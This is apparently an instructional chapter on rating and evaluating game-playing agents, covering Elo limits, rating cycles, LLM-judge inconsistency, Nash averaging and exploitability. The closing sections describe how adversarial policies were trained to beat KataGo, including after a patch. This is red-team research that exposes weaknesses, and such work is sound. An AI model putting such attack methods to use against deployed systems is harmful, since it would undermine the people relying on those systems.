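Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, rated players on their moves instead of their results. They had chess programs analyse positions in depth, measured how the players' choices compared with the programs' judgments, and matched these measurements to levels on the Elo scale. This let them test whether players with the same Elo rating in different years had made equally good decisions. A player's score under this method does not depend on who else was in the pool, and it does not improve when an opponent blunders. The method also provides much more data than game results do. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but Regan (2012) estimates that these contain about 1,500 significant move decisions.

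Regan and Haworth found little or no inflation in chess ratings over the previous forty years, meaning that a given rating had stood for roughly the same quality of play throughout. If they are right, much of the rise in the top players' average rating since 2000 probably reflects better chess, at least up to 2011. But Regan and Haworth, writing later with Biswas in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, list the absence of inflation among several counter-intuitive findings that need further investigation.

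## Testing whether one number can rank the agents

A rating can predict results correctly only if one number per agent is enough to describe who beats whom. The most obvious way this fails is non-transitivity, where the results contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. "Beating" here means scoring more than 50% over many games, so a cycle is a lasting feature of the agents rather than luck.

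### What cycles and copies do to a rating

Three hypothetical agents are named Rock, Paper and Scissors. Paper wins 80% of its games against Rock, Rock wins 80% against Scissors, and Scissors wins 80% against Paper. If every pair plays equally often, all three agents average 50%. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives them equal ratings and predicts 50% for every pairing, which is off by 30 percentage points each time. Playing more games doesn't reduce this error. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) concludes that Elo has no predictive power in games of this kind.

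Equal ratings are at least a fair summary of a pool in which no agent is best. Now suppose someone adds an exact copy of Rock, which scores 50% against the original.

| Agent | Average score against the other three | Bradley-Terry rating |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 60% | +53 |
| Rock and its copy | 50% | 0 |
| Scissors | 40% | −53 |

Paper now ranks first, although no agent plays differently. The fitted ratings predict that Paper will beat Scissors 65% of the time, but it actually wins 20%. With ten Rocks in the pool, Paper would be rated 174 points above the Rocks and Scissors 174 points below them.

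Paper's developer could exploit this by entering copies of Rock under other names. Copies also appear without any intent to manipulate the ratings. Pools often contain several versions of one program, and public leaderboards based on human votes include near-copies.

Copies can also distort ratings in a pool that has no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. Ratings fitted to these three agents predict that A will beat C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction falls to about 63%, because most of the evidence about A and C now comes from their close games against B.

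### Wrong rankings without a cycle

Even without cycles or copies, a rating can put two agents in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player examples. Suppose player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The natural order is 1, 2, 3. But player 2 averages 70% against its two opponents, while player 1 averages 55%. When every pair plays equally often, Bradley-Terry ratings follow the average scores, so player 2 is rated 77 points above player 1. These ratings predict that player 2 will beat player 1 61% of the time, when it actually does so 45% of the time.

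More generally, suppose player 1 wins a share γ of its games against each of the others, and player 2 wins a share δ of its games against player 3. The ratings put player 2 above player 1 whenever δ > 3γ − 1. If γ is 55%, this happens when δ exceeds 65%. The reversal is impossible if γ is two thirds or more.

The model fails here because it assumes that log-odds add up along a chain, and results can be transitive without being additive in this way. Player 2 does score more against this pool, which is what counts in a league, so its higher rating is correct in that sense. The rating is wrong as a prediction that player 2 would beat player 1.

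### How common cycles are

Cycles occur between real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for eight Go programs, seven of them variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo. A variant with a value network beat a variant with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy variant won all its games against the eighth program, Zen, and Zen beat the value variant in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

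Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, looked for a general pattern across nine games. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 agents by running search programs, some of which tried to lose, at different depths and with different random seeds. They then sorted the agents into groups by Nash clustering, which finds a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average, puts the members of that mixture in the top group, removes them and repeats. An agent that beats all the rest forms a group by itself. A large group contains agents that the method can't put in order.

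The groups were small among the strongest and weakest agents and largest in the middle, which explains the spinning top in the paper's title. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that middling players can follow many styles that counter one another, while very strong players have few good options. The pattern did not hold in Blotto, a troop-allocation game that theorists study, where the groups kept growing toward the top. Strong play there requires choosing randomly among more and more allocations.

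The paper also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses hypothetical players who signal an identification number to each other with their early moves. Each player then looks up in a shared table whether it should win or lose against that opponent, and plays accordingly. This method can produce any pattern of results, but nobody plays Go this way, and the proof doesn't show how often an evaluator will encounter huge cycles.

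Agents made by varying a search program may also differ from other players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, therefore studied human games, using more than a billion records from two online chess servers. They measured non-transitivity by Nash clustering and by counting three-way cycles, and found the same shape, with a peak between about 1,300 and 1,700 points, where most players' ratings also lie. They suggest that cycles make it harder for players in this range to improve, though the overlap doesn't establish that.

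The middle of the rating range matters most to evaluators because many current agents are there. The human ratings estimated for o3 and Grok in the first Game Arena chess exhibition both fall inside the range that Sanjaya and colleagues identified. Language models may not form the same cycles as people at those ratings, but evaluators have good reason to check.

### Cycles in the preferences of LLM judges

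When a language model compares answers, the judge itself can create cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. They took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive.

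With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% in every case. Much of this came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. More than 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's sets of comparisons included at least one preference that changed when the answers swapped places. Position bias is not the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping made no difference.

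These inconsistencies largely cancelled out over the whole set of instructions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and found no cycle in the models' overall results. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale exactly. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo scored 50% against GPT-4o, which scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%.

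Small deviations like this were enough to disturb rankings against a single baseline. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings by using each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them, and on average two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models. Some of this instability is probably chance, since closely matched models swap places when the data change slightly.

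Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, this method raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 82.1% to 86.3%. The gain is small. Kendall correlation depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, and with 20 models and no ties, that number rose from 173 to 177 out of 190. The round robin also used many more comparisons per model, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.

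A version that pairs each new model with opponents near its current estimated strength did almost as well. It needs five comparisons between models to place a new one among 20, while a round robin needs 19.

Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist reduced the cycles slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) also reports limited gains from better prompts, and proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the judge's training data instead. Xu and colleagues tested only two judges, both now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

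### How to test a pool

An evaluator who has stored the results of every pairing can check the single-scale assumption without playing any more games:

1. Fit the ratings and calculate a predicted win rate p for each pair. Divide the difference between the observed and predicted rates by its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for n games.
2. Square these values and add them up. If the model holds, the total should be close to the number of pairs minus the number of agents plus one. For a round robin of ten agents, that is 45 − 10 + 1 = 36, and chance alone would push the total above 51 only about 5% of the time.
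3. List the pairs with the largest differences, and those in which the rating picks the wrong favourite.
4. Count the cycles in which every win rate is clearly above 50%.
5. Split the matrix of results into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

In the rock-paper-scissors pool, with 100 games per pair, every result would be six standard errors from its prediction. In a very large pool, even a trivial misfit will be statistically significant, so the sizes of the individual differences between results and predictions matter more than their total. An evaluator who cares about the top three places can accept a bad prediction for games between the tenth- and thirtieth-ranked agents.

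The fourth step needs a high threshold because cycles can appear by chance. If three agents are equally strong, their three pairings have eight equally likely patterns of winners (leaving out ties), and two of these are cycles. Ten equal agents make 120 groups of three, so about 30 would appear cyclic. With 100 games per pair, an evaluator could count only cycles in which each winner scored at least 60%, which is two standard errors above an even result.

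The split in the fifth step comes from Balduzzi and colleagues. Convert each win rate to a lead in Elo points, and average each agent's leads over the whole pool, counting its lead over itself as zero. The average is the agent's transitive rating. Whatever the differences between these ratings don't explain is the cyclic part. The earlier pool of A, B and C, in which A scored 55% against B and 75% against C while B scored 85% against C, splits as follows:

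| Pairing | Observed lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 35 | −14 | +48 |
| B over C | 301 | 253 | +48 |
| A over C | 191 | 239 | −48 |

(Figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.)

In the cyclic part, as in rock-paper-scissors, A gains 48 points against B, B gains 48 against C, and C gains 48 against A. This part accounts for only about 5% of the sum of the squared leads, and the pool contains no actual cycle. Even so, it is large enough to put B ahead of A on the transitive ratings. A single scale fits the results exactly only when the cyclic part is zero for every pair.

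A win rate of 100% converts to an infinite lead, so the evaluator has to lower it slightly, for instance by adding half a win to each side. Random error also adds to the cyclic part. If all pairs in a pool of ten are measured equally well, about 80% of the random variation ends up there. The evaluator must also estimate how large a cyclic part to expect from chance, by simulating results from the fitted ratings with the same number of games per pair.

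### More numbers per agent

When the test finds serious cycles, one remedy is to describe each agent by more than one number. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, keeps an ordinary rating r and adds at least two numbers that represent style. In its simplest form, with style numbers a and b,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = r_i − r_j + a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

The last two terms can favour Paper over Rock, Rock over Scissors and Scissors over Paper at the same time. If the three agents have equal ratings and their pairs (a, b) are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.27, the formula gives the correct winner of each match an 80% chance of winning.

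For the three Go programs, multidimensional Elo correctly picked the favourite in every pairing. It gave the value variant a 72% chance of beating the policy variant, compared with Elo's 41% and a true figure of 70%. But a formula with three numbers per agent will nearly always fit past results better than one with a single number, so the fairer test is to predict pairings left out of the fit. Bertrand and colleagues report that a related method, which replaces each agent's rating with a pair of numbers, predicts results better than Elo. The earlier results from Tang and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers improve predictions only when there are enough games per player.

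Multidimensional Elo also doesn't solve the ranking problem. Its r is still an average over the pool, so copies of Rock still raise Paper.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent to the pool doesn't change the ratings. The method uses a game in which two players each choose the probabilities of fielding each agent in the pool, and the payoff is the expected log-odds of winning. At least one set of probabilities is unbeatable on average, and if there are several, the method takes the most even one. An agent's score is its average log-odds of winning against agents drawn with those probabilities.

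In the rock-paper-scissors pool, the unbeatable team uses each agent a third of the time, and all three score zero. If an evaluator adds a copy of Rock, the team uses each Rock a sixth of the time, and every agent still scores zero. Weak agents outside the unbeatable team don't affect the scores either, so the evaluator can include every available agent.

The drawback is that a few results can change the ranking sharply. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C is slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If A is slightly ahead of C, A beats both of the others and becomes the whole team. B's score then drops by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points, although none of its own results changed, and B ranks far below C despite beating it 82% of the time. A few lucky games between A and C could cause this.

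A similar problem arises when evaluators use the method on agents and tasks together, with one side choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks hardest for them. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents and 54 Atari games, and the equilibrium gave weight to only four of the games. After they added a human player and a random one, the equilibrium again gave weight to four games, but only one of them was from the original four. The human replaced one of the four agents that had tied for first place.

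Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to weight agents or tasks differently. An evaluator who mainly wants to keep copies from skewing the ratings can instead count all versions of one program as a single opponent.

### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task, or each game between agents, as a voter who ranks the agents. This avoids comparing scores from different tasks and lets evaluators draw on a long literature about the properties of elections. If one agent beats every other agent head to head, some voting methods always choose it. In the example from Bertrand and colleagues, these methods put player 1 first. Some methods are also unaffected by adding copies of an agent. A third property is that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set.

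Of the nine methods that Lanctot and colleagues compared, only maximal lotteries has all three properties. It resembles Nash averaging but uses the difference between votes for and against as the payoff. To produce a full ranking, the evaluator removes the winner or winning group and repeats the calculation.

The table below shows the results of several methods on two of the pools above, with leads in Elo points where the method provides them. Copeland's method ranks agents by how many opponents they beat head to head.

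| Method | Rock, its copy, Paper and Scissors | Players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Paper first by 53 | Player 2 first by 77 |
| Multidimensional Elo | Paper first by 60, all win rates right | Player 2 first by 136, all win rates right |
| Nash averaging | All tie | Player 1 first by 35, players 2 and 3 tie |
| Copeland | Paper first, Scissors last | 1, 2, 3 |
| Repeated maximal lotteries | All tie | 1, 2, 3 |

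Nash averaging rates players 2 and 3 equally because they do equally well against player 1, even though player 2 beats player 3 in 95% of their games. Maximal lotteries does best on these two pools, but it only ranks the agents and doesn't predict how often one will beat another. Voting on tasks also discards the size of each win, as Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested several methods on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. They measured how well each method predicted the finishing order in games held back from the calculation. Among the voting methods, Copeland's made significantly fewer errors than Elo, but the Borda count, which awards points for each finishing place, made significantly more, so switching from ratings to votes does not in itself improve predictions.

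### Games with more than two sides

Nash averaging works only when two sides have directly opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players, including players who can gain together. In this method, a coordinator draws a combination of strategies, one for each player. The draws are in equilibrium if no player could expect to gain by ignoring the coordinator and always using one fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the expected change in payoff from switching to it, so the best possible rating is zero and worse strategies have negative ratings. Among all the equilibria, the method picks the one in which switching lowers payoffs as much as possible. Adding copies of a strategy doesn't change any rating.

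Marris and colleagues applied this to language models on LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. They set up a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses tasks that separate the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with an advantage on different tasks. The tie is a reasonable answer if nobody knows which tasks matter. A developer who only needs good summaries would learn more from the summarising scores, where Gemini had the advantage.

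Game Arena used equilibrium ratings for Werewolf in 2026. These ratings use an equilibrium calculated from the table of results between the competing models. This is not an equilibrium of Werewolf itself, so a top-rated model doesn't necessarily speak and vote as well as possible.

The methods in this section deal with cycles or copies, but all their scores are still relative to the pool. Suppose an outside program could beat each of Rock, Paper and Scissors 90% of the time. Before it joins the pool, Nash averaging gives all three a score of zero, the highest available. Once it joins, it alone makes up the unbeatable team, and the other three drop to the equivalent of −382 points. An evaluator can look for such an opponent by training one specifically to beat the agent, but recalculating the existing results won't reveal it.

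## Scoring against fixed opponents, unseen populations and best play

A fixed-standard score depends on the standard, not on which other agents an evaluator is testing. For agents that interact, the standard is usually a panel of frozen opponents, a group of co-players that the agent did not meet in training, or the best possible play.

### The ceiling on a frozen panel

The earlier procedure for testing checkpoints against a frozen panel also works for finished agents. The result is a win rate or, if the size of a win or loss matters, an average return (the points or money won per game).

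The trouble starts when agents become much stronger than the panel. Suppose an agent wins 99 of 100 games against a frozen opponent. That converts to a lead of 798 Elo points, but by the standard-error formula given earlier, the standard error is

173.7 / √(100 × 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 175 points.

An exact 95% interval runs from about 500 to 1,440 points. Suppose two agents have true leads of 800 and 1,000 points over this opponent. They win 99.0% and 99.7% of their games, so in 100 games the weaker agent loses 1 on average and the stronger loses about 0.3. Each would have to play about 1,140 games against the opponent before the difference between their win rates was twice its standard error. If they played each other instead, the stronger agent would score 76%, and about 15 games would be enough.

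Measuring a lead takes 2.8 times as many games at a win rate of 90% as it does in an even match, for the same precision. It takes 5.3 times as many at 95% and 25 times as many at 99%. A good time to add a harder opponent is therefore when the best agent reaches a win rate of about 90% against the hardest panel member, while the old panel can still be used to measure the agent.

Adding the new opponent to the average would make later scores incomparable with earlier ones. Suppose an agent scores 99%, 98%, 97% and 90% against a panel of four, for an average of 96%, and 40% against a fifth opponent. Including the fifth lowers the average to 84.8%, although the agent has not changed. The evaluator should keep the average over the original four as one series and start a second for the new opponent. Running stored copies of older agents against the new opponent extends the second series back in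 time.

### A panel of 43 Rock, Paper, Scissors programs

Developers can also tune an agent to a known panel. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an agent gains from having met its opponents before. In a single throw of Rock, Paper, Scissors there is nothing to learn, and a player who chooses at random breaks even against everyone. But their matches last 1,000 throws, so a player can look for patterns in the opponent's earlier choices. Acting on those patterns may make the player predictable in turn.

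The panel consists of 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Some are weak on purpose, such as one that always plays rock and another that follows the digits of pi. The strongest keep several predictions of the opponent's next move and switch to whichever has been working. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

Lanctot and colleagues measure each agent's average return per match against an opponent drawn at random from the panel, and its average loss to the panel member that does best against it. They subtract the loss from the return to get a combined score.

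| Program | Average return | Loss to its worst opponent in the panel | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 |
| Random play | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 |

(Figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.)

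RussRocker4 has the eighth-highest average return of the 43, but one opponent takes more than half of the available points from it, and it comes 29th on the combined score. Random play, which never wins or loses much, comes 17th. Random play has no worst opponent, so its 1.2 in the third column is an artefact of taking the largest of many noisy averages.

The second measurement can show progress that the average doesn't show. Language models from the Chinchilla family predicted the opponent's next move, and the agent then played whatever would beat it. Increasing the model's size from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters barely changed the average return, from 198.6 to 201.0, but reduced the loss to the worst opponent from 165.4 to 45.8.

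Lanctot and colleagues mention that other uses may call for weighting the two measurements unequally. A program can also do worse than its worst result within the panel. When the researchers trained eight learning agents against each program and kept the best result, the average loss rose from 316 points to 420.

One experiment tested for tuning by training an agent with IMPALA, a standard learning method. After training against all 43 programs, the agent earned about 220 points per match against them. When it trained against 33 and then played the other ten, it earned only 120 to 130, averaged over 50 ways of choosing the ten. Some of the drop may come from having fewer opponents to learn from, but most of it probably comes from facing unfamiliar programs. The best learning agent earned 258 points after training against the same 43 programs that tested it. The large language model earned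 201 points without any training on the game, so the 57-point gap is poor evidence that the learning agent is better at playing unfamiliar opponents.

### Co-players the agent has never met

Keeping some opponents out of training prevents this kind of familiarity. *OPtions as REsponses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used 14 held-out opponents in two games based on Rock, Paper, Scissors. Players walk around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and their rewards in a confrontation depend on what each has collected. The researchers trained 12 of the opponents with rewards for specialising, four in each item, and let the other two learn without those rewards. Standard learning agents did badly against these opponents. A new type of agent, OPRE, designed to infer what an opponent was collecting and choose a response, did much better.

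Melting Pot applies the idea on a larger scale. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) presents about 85 test scenarios built from 21 games for two to sixteen players. Some games are purely competitive, some are purely cooperative, and many are mixed-motive. Developers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like. The evaluator then tests the agents in the same game with a background population of players they never trained with. The agents cannot learn during the test.

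The score is the per-capita return, which is the average return of the tested agents alone. If m of the N players are tested agents, it is

R̄ = (1/m) × (sum of the expected returns of the m tested agents).

Suppose two tested agents join three background players. The tested agents earn 12 and 8 points, and the background players earn 20 each. The per-capita return is 10, because it averages only the tested agents' points. The evaluator can report the background players' average separately to show whether the tested agents did well at the others' expense.

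The mix of players determines what a scenario tests. If the tested agents are in the majority, it tests whether their way of playing together still works with a few background players present. If they are in the minority, they may have to notice and follow the background players' customs. Another type of scenario has no background players and fills every seat with a copy of the same agent. Leibo and colleagues compare this to asking "what if everyone behaved like that?" It can expose groups that have learned a fixed division of labour. For example, in a game where players keep two chemical cycles running, OPRE agents did well together, but copies of a single agent did badly.

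Making so many background players by hand would take a lot of work, so the researchers trained them with special rewards for particular behaviours. In a game where players must clean a river to keep berries growing, one background player cleans only when others do. The researchers checked each candidate in 10 to 30 games and rejected those that did not behave as intended.

Scores from training are poor evidence of how well an agent will perform with unfamiliar agents. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents for their own reward and others for the group's average reward. In two coordination games, both kinds scored about equally well among the agents they had trained with. In the test scenarios, the agents trained for group reward with two of the learning methods scored much closer to random play. They had met only cooperative partners in training, and selfish agents could exploit them.

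A good result against unfamiliar players still applies only to the players in the test. OPRE had excelled against the 14 held-out competitors, but on average over Melting Pot it came second to V-MPO, a general-purpose learning method. The test maps are also familiar, because agents train in the same games. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) tested unfamiliar maps separately and found that training on more maps improved play on 100 new ones, while training with more varied co-players helped in only some of the four games. An evaluator who wants to claim that an agent copes with both new maps and new co-players needs to vary both.

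McKee and colleagues also measure how varied a background population is by estimating the probability that two randomly chosen members would act differently in the same situation. A population of near-copies scores close to 0, and one whose members always disagree scores 1. Players that choose at random can also raise the score, so a high score doesn't guarantee many distinct styles.

Melting Pot's published scores need care for another reason. Leibo and colleagues rescale the returns in each scenario so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose a random agent earns 10 points, agent A earns 40 and the best agent earns 60. A's score is 0.6. If a new agent then earns 110, A's score falls to 0.3, although its return is still 40. The rescaled score is therefore partly relative, and only the raw return is a fixed-standard score. The background players are also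 public, so the test relies on developers following the rule against training with them. (The Concordia contest, which the next section describes, tests language-model agents on similar principles.)

### Measuring the distance from best play

In a solved game such as Nim, an evaluator can mark each move right or wrong. That doesn't work in Rock, Paper, Scissors or poker, where good play means mixing choices unpredictably, so always throwing rock is a mistake even though no single throw of rock is. For these games, researchers judge the whole strategy by how much it would lose to the opponent that does best against it.

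Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definition for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let v(π, b) be the expected result of strategy π against opponent b, and let v* be the result when both sides play as well as possible. The shortfall of π is

δ(π) = v* − (the lowest value of v(π, b) over all opponents b).

The opponent that produces this lowest value is called the best response to π. If the two seats differ, as in poker, exploitability is the average shortfall across both. The two values of v* cancel out in that average, so the evaluator doesn't need to know them.

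For example, one of the 43 Rock, Paper, Scissors programs plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, whatever its opponent does.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Opponent's average gain per throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60% | 20% | +0.4 |
| Paper | 20% | 60% | −0.4 |
| Scissors | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Always playing rock is the best response. If both sides play optimally, the expected score is zero, so the program's exploitability is 0.4 points per throw, or 400 per match. Lanctot and colleagues measured a loss of 399.8 against its toughest opponent in the panel. This is expected because the panel includes the program that always plays rock.

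In rock-paper-scissors, uniformly random play has an exploitability of zero, the best possible score, but it only breaks even on average against an opponent that always plays rock, when playing paper would win every throw. An agent with low exploitability can't lose much on average to any opponent, but it needs a high average return to show that it takes advantage of the opponents it actually meets. An agent can rarely have both in this game, because exploiting an opponent's pattern requires departing from random play, which makes the agent exploitable.

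Exploitability also differs from the score against a perfect opponent. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent at Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, and tested it against a program built with a method that approaches best play. The agent lost 0.72 points per game, but its exploitability was 2.39 points, slightly worse than the 2.37 for an agent that acts at random. A perfect poker player guards against losses but doesn't target an opponent's particular weaknesses, so an agent that loses modestly to one may still lose heavily to another opponent.

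### Why large games give only a lower bound

Calculating a best response means working through every situation that could arise. This is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit game, which has about 10^160.

An evaluator can still search for a strong opponent by freezing the tested agent. The frozen agent is then part of the environment, like the rules, so a standard learning method can train an opponent to win as much as possible from it. A best response would do at least as well, so the trained opponent's average winnings over enough games give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the trained opponent wins nothing, the agent may be hard to exploit, or the training may have failed.

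Timbers and colleagues combined learning with a search that could consult the tested agent's strategy. They ran this method and an older test, which looks ahead only one action, on simple hold'em players whose exact exploitability is known. The figures below are in big blinds, summed over the two seats.

| Tested player | Exact value | Trained opponent | One-action test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |
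| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The trained opponent did better against the random player, finding nearly all of its weakness, while the one-action test did better against the caller because it assumes that its opponent will keep calling. An evaluator can run several such tests and report the largest loss, since each is a valid lower bound. The evaluator should then confirm that figure with fresh games, as with gating in self-play.

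### Poker programs that lost more than by folding

The one-action test comes from *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016), and its results surprised people who judged poker programs by tournaments. The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were almost level, with a margin of less than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands in every match between them. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

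Lisý and Bowling's test, called local best response, plays ordinary hands of poker against the program. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats all the private cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the program acts, the test looks up how often the program would have taken that action with each possible pair of cards, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
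3. On its own turn, it calculates the expected profit from calling and from each bet size it may use. It assumes that after its action nobody will bet again.
4. It takes the most profitable action, or folds if none is profitable.

The researchers tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier entries from the University of Alberta. The winner's developers could not take part before the deadline. Each figure is the program's loss in big blinds per 100 hands, averaged over 100,000 hands.

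| Program | Test may only fold or call | Test may also bet the pot or everything, in the last two rounds | Test may choose from 56 options, in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 52 | 402 | 376 |
| Act1 | 41 | 260 | 330 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 385 | 468 |
| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 404 | 506 |

Every program lost more than 318 big blinds per 100 hands in at least one version of the test, with 97.5% confidence. A player who folded every hand would have lost less than a quarter as much.

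Each program was built by solving a smaller version of poker that treated similar hands as identical, then applying the solution to the real game. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to this grouping of hands. Hyperborean 2014 lost 479 big blinds per 100 hands even when the test used only bet sizes included in its smaller game. Programs that share this weakness rarely exploit it in each other, so more tournament games between them would not have exposed it.

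These losses don't predict what an ordinary opponent would win. The test could look up how the program would play every possible hand, whereas a person at the table sees only the bets and sometimes the cards. The test also doesn't predict who would win a match. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, but Slumbot beat it in the competition. The results do refute the claim that these programs were close to best play.

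A low result on the test can be misleading. Lisý and Bowling built another program that didn't group cards but considered only two sizes of bet. When the test was limited to the same bets, it lost 54 big blinds per 100 hands to this program, although a full best response using only those bets would have won 9. With 56 betting options in the last two rounds, the test won 240. More options could also reduce the test's winnings. When it could use all 56 from the first round, its winnings against Slumbot fell from 376 to 76 because it bet too much too early.

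### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

A single number for exploitability is less useful in chess and Go, because an agent with even one reliably exploitable weakness gets the maximum value. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent with one beatable line would have the same exploitability as an agent that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard it is to learn to beat the agent, for example by how much training it takes.

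*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program trained by playing a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones, which played first without search and then with increasing amounts of it.

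The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

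They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than any human. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

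The same attacker loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the attacker. A rating based only on its games against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points ahead of KataGo and make it look like the best Go player in the world. This cycle also qualifies the spinning-top pattern that Czarnecki and colleagues described, in which cycles become rarer among very strong players. For most of their games, the researchers made agents by varying a search program, not by training one agent to beat another.

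The attack shows that winning against every normal opponent is not evidence of safety against an opponent that looks for mistakes. It doesn't show that KataGo is weak in ordinary games. People had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws. But a weakness that is irrelevant to today's opponents can decide ordinary games once someone publishes it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without computer help. Other people have since used similar attacks against several leading Go programs.

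### Testing a defence with a new attacker

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. The weakness remained, though that fixed opponent could no longer exploit it. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, using about half as much training as it had needed originally, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

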